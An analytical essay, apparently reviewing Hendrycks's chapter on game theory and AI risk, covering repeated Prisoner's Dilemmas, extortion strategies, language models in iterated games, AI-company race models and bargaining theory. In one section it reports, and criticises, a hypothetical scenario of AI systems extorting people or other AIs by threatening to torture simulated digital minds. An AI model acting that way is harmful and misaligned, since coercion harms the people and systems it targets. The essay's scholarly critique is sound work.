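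Mutual defection in every round is the only outcome consistent with backward reasoning. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that it is also the only equilibrium outcome. But many different strategies lead to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry gives the example of a player who would stop defecting only if the other player cooperated in round fifteen. If the other player never cooperates, this strategy looks the same as constant defection.

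Backward induction requires each player to be sure that the other reasons the same way. Suppose Alice thinks Bob is either a grudger or someone who always confesses. She could start by staying silent, continue for as long as he does, and confess in the last round. In a two-round game, this beats constant confession only if she thinks the chance that he is a grudger is above 71%. The threshold falls to 22% in a ten-round game and 2.5% in a hundred-round game. A small doubt about the other player can therefore make early cooperation rational even when everyone knows the end date.

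Hendrycks allows for such doubts, but he also writes that AI systems will cooperate only if they are sufficiently uncertain about whether their interactions are about to end. This is not quite right, because the threshold is for how likely the systems are to meet again. Two systems certain to keep meeting for ever would have the strongest reason to cooperate.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that played the repeated game. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose its moves at random, and the program with the highest average payoff won. The first tournament attracted 14 entries and the second 63.

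Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won both times. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

In Axelrod's second tournament, T was 5, R was 3, P was 1 and S was 0. With these payoffs, a grudger's threat works if the chance of another round is at least one half, while tit-for-tat's milder threat needs a chance of at least two thirds. Axelrod told entrants that each round had a 0.346% chance of being the last, so the chance of another was over 99%. In practice, he drew five match lengths beforehand, which ranged from 63 to 308 rounds and averaged 151.

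Tit-for-tat can't outscore its partner in a match, because it defects only after its partner has, but it can still win a tournament. Suppose two tit-for-tat players and one constant defector play each other for 200 rounds per match. The defector gets 5 points in the first round of each match and 1 in every later round, so it wins both its matches 204 to 199 and ends with 408 points. The tit-for-tat players also get 600 points each from playing each other, so they end with 799 each.

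Axelrod thought tit-for-tat succeeded because it never defects first, retaliates, forgives, does not try to outdo its partner, and is simple. Hendrycks points out that cooperative strategies do well only if there are enough cooperative partners. Popular accounts drew a more general lesson from Axelrod's explanation, that nice strategies win, which Hendrycks rightly calls a misconception.

### Mistakes and different rivals

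Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, and they take turns defecting until another mistake breaks the pattern. With Axelrod's payoffs, each then averages 2.5 instead of 3. With the jail terms, each averages four years a round, which is worse than if both had confessed every time. A more forgiving version, generous tit-for-tat, sometimes cooperates after a defection, which ends the cycle of retaliation.

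Knight and colleagues recovered the original code of all 63 programs and ran Axelrod's second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in about 63% of the runs. A more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which officially finished third, won 31%, so it might have won the original tournament with different random numbers. It behaves much like tit-for-tat, but it has ways to escape cycles of retaliation, and every 25 rounds it checks whether its partner is worth cooperating with.

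When each move had a 1% chance of flipping by accident, the average rate of cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and several middling programs rose to the top. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. The test is a little unfair to the original entrants, who might have written more forgiving programs if they had known that mistakes would happen.

A strategy's ranking also depends on which rivals it faces. People who entered the second tournament knew that tit-for-tat had won the first, and many designed programs to resemble it or cooperate with it. Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, bringing the total to 272. Borufsen's program was now the best of the originals, in 16th place, and most of the strategies above it were produced with machine learning. They cooperated with one another and exploited weaker players.

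Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained strategies that won standard tournaments against more than 170 opponents. But a strategy that wins against some opponents may do poorly against others. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, tested 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that performed well in every kind of tournament. This means that one cannot safely predict whether AI systems will be nice or ruthless without knowing which other systems they will meet.

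### How Extort-2 works

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), the computational scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson showed that one player can fix a relationship between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other does. They called the strategies that do this **zero-determinant strategies**, after a determinant in their proof that the strategies set to zero. The finding surprised game theorists, who had studied the game for decades without fully recognising these strategies.

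Hendrycks's example is Extort-2, which consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In the table below, Alice plays Extort-2 against Bob with Axelrod's payoffs. A player's surplus is their payoff minus 1, the payoff from mutual defection. The "change" column is Alice's chance of cooperating in the next round minus her previous move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection.

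| Previous round | Alice's chance of cooperating next | Change | Alice's surplus | Bob's surplus | Alice's surplus minus twice Bob's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 8/9 | −1/9 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Only Alice cooperated | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 | 4 | −9 |
| Only Bob cooperated | 1/3 | +1/3 | 4 | −1 | 6 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four probabilities agree with Press and Dyson's formula for an extortion factor of 2, and the table shows why they work. Over a long match, Alice's rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall indefinitely, so the changes must average to zero. In every row, the last column is 18 times the change, so it must also average to zero. This means that Alice's average surplus is twice Bob's. Bob's behaviour affects how often each row occurs, but he cannot alter this ratio.

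If Bob always cooperates, Alice cooperates in three quarters of the rounds and defects in the rest. She averages 3.5 and he averages 2.25, so their surpluses are 2.5 and 1.25. Bob can't do better while Alice keeps to her strategy. If he defects more often, he lowers his own average and lowers hers by twice as much.

Alice can gain only so much by raising the extortion factor. With a factor of 3, her best score is about 3.73 and Bob's is about 1.91. As the factor rises further, her best score approaches 4.33 and his approaches 1. Bob could get 1 by defecting every time, so he then has almost no reason to cooperate.

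A partner who always defects holds both players to a payoff of 1, so Hendrycks isn't quite right that an extortionist can ensure a higher payoff than its partner in any match. Tit-for-tat does the same, because it retaliates after Alice's unprovoked defections, and once both have defected in the same round, neither cooperates again.

Extortion works best against a partner who adapts to it without understanding what is happening. Press and Dyson simulated a player who made small changes to improve his own score against an extortion factor of 5. In all ten runs they show, he ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 to the extortionist's 3.94. A partner who understands the situation can refuse to cooperate until the terms improve, but his refusal achieves nothing if the extortionist has committed to her strategy and stopped paying attention.

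### Does extortion survive?

Extort-2's tournament record is the opposite of tit-for-tat's. Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes a tournament that the biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran with about 20 strategies. Extort-2 won more matches than any strategy except constant defection, but came second to last in points.

Extort-2 is at a disadvantage in a population because its players also meet each other. Two Extort-2 players cannot each have twice the other's surplus unless both surpluses are zero, so they get 1 each. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak, two pioneers of evolutionary game theory, made this point in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an online discussion of the result.

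The payoffs above show that whether extortion spreads depends on the other strategies in the population. In a large population of unconditional cooperators, a lone extortionist averages 3.5 while the others average 3, so extortion spreads. It stops spreading when extortionists make up two sevenths of the population, because by then they meet each other too often. In a population of tit-for-tat players, an extortionist gets only 1 while the others get 3 from each other, so extortion does not spread.

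Most studies that allowed more strategies to compete found that extortion does not last. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) concluded that such strategies evolve into less coercive ones, unless their players can recognise each other and extort only outsiders. That exception could matter for AI systems, since copies of a program might be able to recognise each other.

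*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) found that extortion cannot be the final outcome of evolution but can help cooperation to emerge. The payoffs suggest how this happens. An extortionist among constant defectors gets 1, the same as everyone else, so extortion can spread by chance. A cooperator who then meets an extortionist gets 2.25, while a defector would get only 1.

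In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) identified generous zero-determinant strategies, which forgive defectors and bear more of the loss than their opponents when the two players fall short of full cooperation. These strategies could replace any uncooperative zero-determinant strategy in all but the smallest populations.

The results also depend on how players learn. In *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) simulated players on a network and found that extortion always died out when players imitated their neighbours. When players instead switched to strategies that would do better against their current neighbours, extortion could coexist with four other strategies if the temptation to defect was large enough or some players had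 many more neighbours than others.

Experiments with people have had mixed results. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), extortioners outscored every person they played but earned less than generous players did. Their partners refused to cooperate fully, giving up some of their own earnings to reduce the extortioners' by more. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) found that extortioners can also earn more than generous players when people play against computers.

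Unequal power seems to help extortioners. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had more power than their partners. Of these stronger players, the 13 who extorted their partners earned 27.1 cents on average, and the 16 who did not earned 22.1. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. The groups were small, and the players chose whether to extort, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

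### From Extort-2 to threats against digital minds

Hendrycks uses these strategies to introduce the possibility that AI systems might extort resources or power from each other or from people. A worse threat is more likely to work, so they would have a reason to threaten the worst things they could devise. He imagines a system that simulates vast numbers of sentient digital minds and threatens to torture them. An AI that cared impartially about all minds would take such a threat seriously at any scale, so the systems we would most like to build might be the easiest to extort. Extortionists also have to carry out some threats to remain credible. Hendrycks considers this unlikely but thinks the suffering could exceed anything in history and make the future worse than no future at all.

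The game supports very little of this. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that extortion, in the technical sense, is a precise algebraic relationship between a player's probabilities of cooperating. Nobody announces a threat, and there is no third party to harm. The extortionist can punish the victim only by ceasing to cooperate, and the victim can always secure a payoff of 1 by defecting. A threat of torture works by making refusal far worse for the victim than never having met the extortionist, which the rules of this game prevent. The model also doesn't cover whether digital minds could suffer or whether anyone could simulate them.

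A player who commits first can still take an unequal share from a partner who adapts. Hendrycks adds that extortion is especially likely to succeed in small groups, after major changes in the environment, and where social dynamics resemble natural selection. The evolutionary studies support the point about small groups but mostly contradict the one about natural selection, though extortion can succeed as a passing stage. The title of Press and Dyson's paper may have added to the confusion, since their "evolutionary opponent" is a single player who adapts. Sigmund and Nowak objected to the word "evolutionary" because evolution needs a population.

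Hendrycks acknowledges that the models rest on fragile assumptions and turns to ransomware and hostage-taking. These are better evidence than the models, and they show that extortion can work even when victims know exactly what is happening. His further claims about AI systems depend on his arguments about the systems' abilities and values, not on Press and Dyson's work.

### Language models in repeated dilemmas

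*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports seven tournaments of the repeated game between classic strategies and language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with almost 32,000 decisions in all. The tournaments varied the chance that a match would end after each round. It was 10%, 25% or 75%, so matches lasted about 10, 4 or 1.3 rounds on average. These settings test the repetition threshold well because, with Axelrod's payoffs, a grudger's threat would deter a rational partner at 10% and 25% but not at 75%. A Bayesian algorithm, which revises its estimates as evidence comes in, performed well throughout, so the language models faced at least one strong conventional opponent.

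In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), other researchers told the models that the game would last ten rounds and which round they were playing. By backward induction, a rational player defects in all ten. Across a wider set of games, the study found that models from different companies and generations have converged on rational play in competitive settings but still differ in how they cooperate. A theory that makes the same prediction for every rational player cannot explain these differences, which may come from training.

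*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) matched language models against classical strategies using Axelrod's payoffs. The models won more often, and by larger margins, as the number of rounds increased. This shows that the models can exploit a long match, but winning matches is a poor guide to how they would do in a tournament, because tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments without winning any matches.

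The wording of the prompt can decide the result. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* warns that a prompt that praises defection would probably produce heavily biased data. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), open models played 100 rounds against either one fixed opponent or changing opponents. The researchers labelled the two moves "blue" and "yellow" to make the game harder to recognise. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold for a grudger is one third, as it is for Alice and Bob, but changing opponents leave little opportunity to punish a particular traitor. The prompt also told each model that it was a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy. The experiment therefore tests how well the models imitate people, and is weaker evidence of what they would do as themselves.

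Mistakes may be a more practical worry than extortion. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which language models, like people, found it hard to restore trust after a betrayal. Models that behave this way are closer to grudgers than to tit-for-tat players, and a single accidental defection between two grudgers ends their cooperation for good.

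## The corporate AI race as an auction in risk

Hendrycks next uses repeated games to explain races between AI companies. Some companies delayed releasing their chatbots because they worried about harmful misinformation. In Hendrycks's terms, the companies that released theirs first switched from cooperating to defecting. They gained attention and investment, and the others then rushed out their own products.

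His **attrition model** describes such a race as an auction in which rivals bid the risk of catastrophe they will accept. It works as follows:

1. Each company chooses the highest probability of catastrophe it will tolerate in order to win. This is its bid, and it cannot take it back.
2. The company with the highest bid wins the whole prize, as long as no catastrophe happens.
3. Every company bears the risk, including those that lose.

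Hendrycks compares the corporate AI race to two drivers speeding towards each other, where the one who swerves loses. He also calls it an **all-pay auction**, in which every bidder pays their bid, including the losers.

Hendrycks then claims that two competitors with the same understanding of their situation will race until they have lost a third of the prize's expected value. A company that values the prize at X will accept a 33% chance of an outcome worth −X. Market pressure can make companies value winning almost as much as survival, so he suggests that they might accept a 33% chance of existential catastrophe. He calls this a toy model and does not derive the number, but he cites three works for the model and its result.

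### Where the one third comes from

The earliest of the three is a 1974 paper on animal conflicts by the biologist John Maynard Smith. It introduced the war of attrition, in which two animals display at each other, both using up time and energy, until one gives up.

The 33% comes from Dafoe's handbook chapter *AI Governance* (2022), which discusses great powers rather than companies. Dafoe reports that each player in a two-player war of attrition typically loses a third of the prize's expected value, so a leader who sees the stakes as existential should be willing to race at up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. Dafoe's source for the one-third figure is the textbook *Algorithmic Game Theory* (2007), which is also the last of Hendrycks's three references.

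The relevant chapter, by the computer scientist Noam Nisan, deals with ordinary auctions. Alice and Bob bid for one item. Each knows their own value for it but not the other's, and each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the winner pays their own bid, each should bid half their value, and the seller receives one third on average. The seller's average revenue is the same if the winner pays the loser's bid instead. In both auctions the loser pays nothing.

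Nisan then proves a more general result, known as revenue equivalence. Suppose two auctions with different rules both give the item to whoever values it most, and someone who values it at zero expects to pay nothing in either. Expected payments are then the same in both. This result covers the all-pay auction, where a bidder with value v bids v²/2, which averages one sixth. The average value is one half, so the average bid is a third of the average value, as Dafoe writes.

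The next step is mistaken because it treats an average across bidders as a limit that each bidder will accept. Someone who values the item at 1 bids 1/2, and someone who values it at 1/2 bids only 1/8. Bids range from almost nothing to half of the bidder's own value.

Hendrycks's version also differs in assuming that both companies have the same understanding of the race and the same prize, X. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) covers the case in which bidders know that they value the prize equally. Each of two bidders picks a random amount between 0 and X, so that the other cannot profit by bidding slightly more. Together they spend X on average, and neither expects to gain anything. Dafoe also mentions models of rent-seeking, in which two players compete for a favour such as a monopoly and together spend half of what it is worth.

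| Contest between two players | Average spending per player, as a share of the prize's average value | Both players together |
|---|---|---|
| All-pay auction, private values between 0 and 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| All-pay auction, known equal values | 1/2 | All of it |
| Rent-seeking contest | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Hendrycks's description matches the second row, but his number comes from the first.

### Can a shared risk be a bid?

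All these results are about money or effort, which only the bidder loses, whereas a risk of catastrophe falls on everyone. If two labs each independently created a one-third risk of disaster, the chance of avoiding both disasters would be 4/9, so the total risk would be 5/9, or about 56%.

Turning money into probability causes another problem, because a catastrophe deprives the winner of the prize, worth X, and also inflicts a further loss of X. A lab that is sure to win therefore expects X(1 − 2p), where p is the probability of catastrophe. When p is one sixth, its expected payoff falls by a third of the prize's value. The lab would accept any probability of catastrophe up to 50% if giving up were worth zero.

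The result of the race depends on how the two bids combine. Hendrycks could mean that the higher bid sets the danger for everybody. Suppose one lab bids 50%. A rival that bids less expects −X/2. If it bids slightly more, it barely raises the danger but wins X whenever there is no catastrophe, so it expects about 0. At 90%, outbidding still improves the rival's expected payoff, from −0.9X to about −0.8X. Bidding slightly more is worthwhile at any risk below 100%, so the only equilibrium with fixed bids is for both labs to bid 100%.

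This is an extreme version of the argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a shared loss cancels out. The paper's model also has only two players and assumes that both learn about safety at the same fixed rate, whatever they spend on it.

If the race instead works like a war of attrition, the answer can indeed be one third. Suppose the danger lasts until one lab gives up, and a catastrophe is equally likely at any moment until then. The lab that gives up gets 0, the other gets X, and a catastrophe gives both −X.

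In the symmetric equilibrium, each lab is indifferent between continuing and giving up, so its rival must be as likely to give up in the next moment as a catastrophe is to occur. The race is therefore equally likely to end with the first lab giving up, the second lab giving up or a catastrophe, which makes the probability of catastrophe one third. Neither Dafoe nor Nisan makes this argument, but it fits Hendrycks's description much better than the auction with private values.

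But the one-third result is fragile, because the game has other equilibria. If one lab is certain that the other will never give up, it should give up immediately, and then there is no danger.

Hendrycks's answer of 33% also depends on treating catastrophe as exactly as bad as the prize is good, which assumes that a company values winning about as much as survival. But the people who run a failed company can find other work, which they could not do after an existential catastrophe. If the prize is worth X and the loss is L, the probability of catastrophe is X/(X + 2L). That is about 5% when the loss is ten times the prize, and 0.5% when it is a hundred times the prize.

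More rivals make catastrophe more likely. With three labs, the probability rises to one half, assuming the overall danger stays the same until only one lab is left. A lab that gives up first is still exposed to the danger while the other two continue, so it has less to gain from giving up.

### Several races

Hendrycks worries that companies will run many such races and erode safety each time. If the races are independent and each carries a one-third risk, the chance of surviving three is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 30%.

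His point does not depend on the 33% figure. With a risk of about 5% per race, the chance of surviving three races is 86%, but it falls to about half after fourteen. The long-run chance of survival depends on whether companies keep running equally dangerous races or learn to make them safer.

Hendrycks also thinks real companies could take more risk than the model predicts, because they may misjudge the risks and because competition may favour those that underestimate them. Dafoe adds that newcomers to all-pay auctions often overbid, and the total paid can far exceed the value of the prize. Each side may also believe it is being more careful than its rival and take more risks in response. These are reasonable worries about any race, and they would apply even if the auction model were wrong.

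### Models that state their assumptions

Other researchers have built models in which the rules, payoffs and information are explicit. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave each team a fixed level of capability and let it choose a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so choosing more safety makes a team less likely to win. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

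If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. If enmity is e, the second team prefers to let the leader win when s(1 − e) is at least as large as s − Δ. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if that is smaller. When enmity is at its maximum of 1, a lead of 0.4 means a 60% risk of disaster and a lead of 0.8 means a 20% risk. With a lead of 0.4, halving enmity also reduces the risk to 20%.

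The table gives the average risk of disaster if enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

More teams make the race closer, so the leader can't be as careful. Teams' knowing how close their rivals are also increases the danger on average. A team that knows it is far ahead can be safe, but one that knows its rival is close behind has to cut safety to almost nothing.

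This model allows only one decision. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any time, from a full stop to top speed. Safety research steadily raises the highest level of capability that is safe. While the leading firm is above that level, disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits.

Suppose the firms' profits grow by 10% a year if both race, and safety research advances at half their top speed. If both slow down to match safety research, their profits grow by 5% a year without any danger. Racing adds 5 percentage points of growth, so if the danger is the same at every speed above the safe one, racing makes the firms jointly better off only when that danger is below 5% a year. Each firm also has a selfish reason to race, because pulling ahead raises its own profits and lowers its rival's.

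Fudenberg and Koh found that firms race when the danger is low. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and at high levels only restraint is. Faster progress in safety and greater patience also favour restraint. In the equilibrium with restraint, a firm that is behind always races, while the leader goes a certain distance past the safe level and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up.

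Hiding new capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain here, because one firm can build up a lead before the other responds. Information has the opposite effect in *Racing to the Precipice*, where each team makes a single choice and learning that a rival is close only gives it a reason to hurry, whereas firms that can respond to each other can use what they learn to punish one that breaks away. Fudenberg and Koh also cite an earlier model by Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), which examines how incomplete information about rivals' unequal capabilities affects investment in safety.

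*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several labs racing from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all the labs, but each lab counts only part of the danger its speed creates. Finishing the race earlier also improves a lab's chance of winning the largest share of the market.

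In the main scenario, three racing labs complete this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on capability research, chosen to maximise the labs' combined payoff, would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%. The labs would be much better off, even without counting the harm to anyone else. If they instead had to use a quarter of their computing power for safety but could still race, the risk would be about 54%.

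These figures cannot confirm or refute Hendrycks's 33%, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted the model so that the labs would choose to race at that speed. The model is useful for estimating how much of the danger comes from the contest for the market. Removing the contest before removing the labs' neglect of the danger to others would close over 90% of the gap between the racing risk and the coordinated risk, or 69% if the full-speed risk were 25% instead of 75%. The contest's share would be smaller if the neglect were removed first.

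Roussel and colleagues' equations show how a lead changes the benefit of racing. In their model of two states, racing improves a state's position by a fixed amount, but luck and technical uncertainty also affect who wins. If the states are level and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale), a state that races alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If uncertainty is five times as high, its chance rises to only 57%.

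Suppose one state has a lead of 0.2 and uncertainty is low. The leader's chance is 88% if both states pause and 97% if it races alone. The state behind has a 12% chance if both pause and a 38% chance if it races alone. A lead therefore gives the leader less reason to race but does little to discourage the state behind.

| Model | More rivals | More information | A larger lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Racing to the Precipice* | More danger | More danger | Leader can be safer |
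| Fudenberg and Koh | Only two firms | Restraint is easier | Leader may pause, follower races |
| Gan | More total danger in the main cases | Publishing all findings at once ends the race | – |
| Roussel and colleagues | Only two states | Doubt about the technology makes a mutual pause easier | Leader gains less by racing |

Gan's result about publishing findings describes an ideal case. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about capabilities, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private.

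Some models of an AI race don't expose every company to the danger. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which companies choose between safe and unsafe development for a hidden number of rounds. A safe choice adds 1 unit of progress and has a cost, while an unsafe choice adds 1.5 and increases the company's own risk of a setback. Only the winner, or those that tie for first, then face that risk. This is closer to Nisan's ordinary auction, where only the winner pays, than to the attrition model. The game suits the danger that a product will fail and ruin its maker, but not a danger that would ruin competitors too.

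### The 2023 account of corporate races

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside used historical examples instead of an auction to make their case. They described how Microsoft rushed out a Bing chatbot that soon threatened users. They also cited the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision, and the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people.

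These cases show that companies under pressure sometimes neglect safety, but most of the victims were customers, workers or neighbours. The companies did not expect to be destroyed along with them, so the cases do not fit an auction in which every bidder bears the same risk. Some cases also involved bad judgement or poor management, whereas the attrition model assumes that both competitors understand the danger.

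The auction offers a reason why a company might knowingly accept a risk to itself. It also suggests that a smaller prize or a greater expected loss, for example, would change that decision. The history is better evidence than the auction that companies cut corners, and the 33% figure adds nothing to it.

Competition does not always have this effect. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum point out that a race could bring beneficial AI sooner. A race becomes dangerous when a developer's interest in speed diverges from everyone's interest in safety.

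### Do AI companies behave like bidders?

Some companies' safety rules take their rivals' behaviour into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and conclude that relaxing its rules would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the decision and keep stronger safeguards than the other developer.

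Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 contained a similar exception. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little to the danger. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate.

Both clauses support part of Hendrycks's account by showing that a competitor's recklessness can weaken a lab's own commitments. The reasoning is the same as in the earlier two-lab example, where a lab cares about how much danger its own racing adds. But neither clause allows a lab to outbid its rivals. Each applies only after another developer has moved first, and OpenAI's also requires OpenAI to remain safer than that developer. The weak point is that each company judges for itself whether the conditions hold.

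Company leaders have also asked for limits. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival developers, soon expressed support. People who wanted only to win at any tolerable risk would have little reason to say this, unless they hoped the others would slow down first. Critics offer another explanation, that government limits could protect the leading companies from competition.

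Later that month, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. In that model, the accord could make each lab safer but would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from speed.

Companies have sometimes held products back. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but at first released only a small version because it worried about misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. Holding back a product counts as cooperation in Hendrycks's chatbot example. GPT-2's staged release is therefore evidence against the idea that companies will always rush to market, though it came before the chatbot rush he describes.

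A lab that holds back a product may still be racing, because it can use the unreleased model to build the next one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer gap between developing a capability and deploying it makes restraint harder, because rivals cannot see how far ahead a company is.

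## Security dilemmas, bargaining failure and flash war

Hendrycks models competition between companies as an auction, and arms races between states as a **security dilemma**, in which one state's defensive measures make another less secure and prompt it to respond in kind. In his example, two peaceful countries watch each other's forces. One notices that the other has stockpiled more advanced weapons, so it builds up its own until they match or exceed its neighbour's. The neighbour responds by building more. Neither wants a war, but both end up with larger arsenals and a greater risk of accidents and misuse.

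Hendrycks's main historical example is the Cold War, which he describes as a Prisoner's Dilemma because neither superpower could risk being the only one to hold back. He expects military AI to follow the same course. Countries that automate their forces can fight faster, so their rivals automate too, until events move too quickly for people to understand or stop.

Two countries that arm only out of fear are in a Stag Hunt rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each would rather that neither armed than be the only one with weapons. Hendrycks seems to assume this later in the chapter, when he suggests that a country could start de-escalation by showing restraint, for example by regulating AI strictly at home. Restraint would not work in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, because the rival would arm whatever the country did.

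### Attack and defence

In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the classic account of the problem, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Hendrycks's description of the spiral omits both factors.

An invented example shows why the first matters. Suppose each country wants 10 units of forces, plus enough to offset its rival's. If half a unit of defence offsets one unit of attacking force, both countries go from 10 units to 15, then 17.5, and level off at 20. If offsetting one unit takes one and a half, they go from 10 to 25, then 47.5, then 81.25, and keep growing.

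The second matters because a peaceful country can then choose to buy only weapons that don't threaten anyone. Fortifications can't be used to invade a neighbour, so the neighbour has little reason to respond to them. If a country buys tanks instead, its neighbour has some warning.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Most dangerous | Countries arm, but the build-up is limited |
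| **Weapons look different** | Countries can show peaceful intentions, but aggression is tempting | Safest |

Experts disagree about whether AI favours attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts fear AI will help attackers invent biological weapons, or find the submarines and mobile launchers that guarantee nuclear retaliation. Jervis thought such submarines made the superpowers safer, because a country that can always retaliate has less need to match every new missile. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), doubts that even superintelligence could easily overcome the countermeasures available to a nuclear power.

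There is more reason for pessimism about telling offensive weapons from defensive ones. A program that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair their own systems or break into someone else's. A perfect missile shield would be defensive in name but would leave the other side unable to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Even a country that had built only defensive systems might struggle to prove it.

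### Why rational states fight

The security dilemma explains only why states arm, so Hendrycks turns to bargaining theory to explain why they fight. The theory owes much to Fearon's article *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon began by asking why wars happen at all, since war destroys things that both sides value and there should always be some agreement that both would prefer to fighting.

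Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would cost each side 10. By fighting, A expects 60 − 10 = 50 and B expects 40 − 10 = 30. A will therefore accept any share above 50 and B will accept any share above 30, so both prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to war. The width of this **bargaining range**, 20, equals the combined cost of fighting.

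Hendrycks gives a similar example of a customer who sues a shop for $40,000 with a 60% chance of winning. Each side would pay $10,000 in legal fees, so any settlement between $14,000 and $34,000 is better for both than going to court. He concludes that conflict is rational for someone who receives an offer outside this range, which is true but does not explain why nobody makes a better offer.

In this theory, two kinds of obstacle can prevent a deal. In a commitment problem, at least one side would later have a reason to break the deal. In an information problem, the sides disagree about what would happen if they fought. Hendrycks lists three commitment problems (power shifts, first-strike advantages and indivisible stakes) and two information problems (honest error and deliberate deception). He also discusses inequality, but places it outside the theory.

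The table shows how each cause changes the example.

| Cause | Change to the example | Least A will accept | Most B will give A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50 | 70 |
| Power shift | A's chance of winning falls to 0.2 next year | 50 now | 30 next year |
| First-strike advantage | Attacking first adds 0.15 to either side's chance | 65 | 55 |
| Indivisible stakes | A must get everything or nothing | 50 | 70 |
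| Poor information | A puts its chance at 0.8, B puts it at 0.5 | 70 | 60 |
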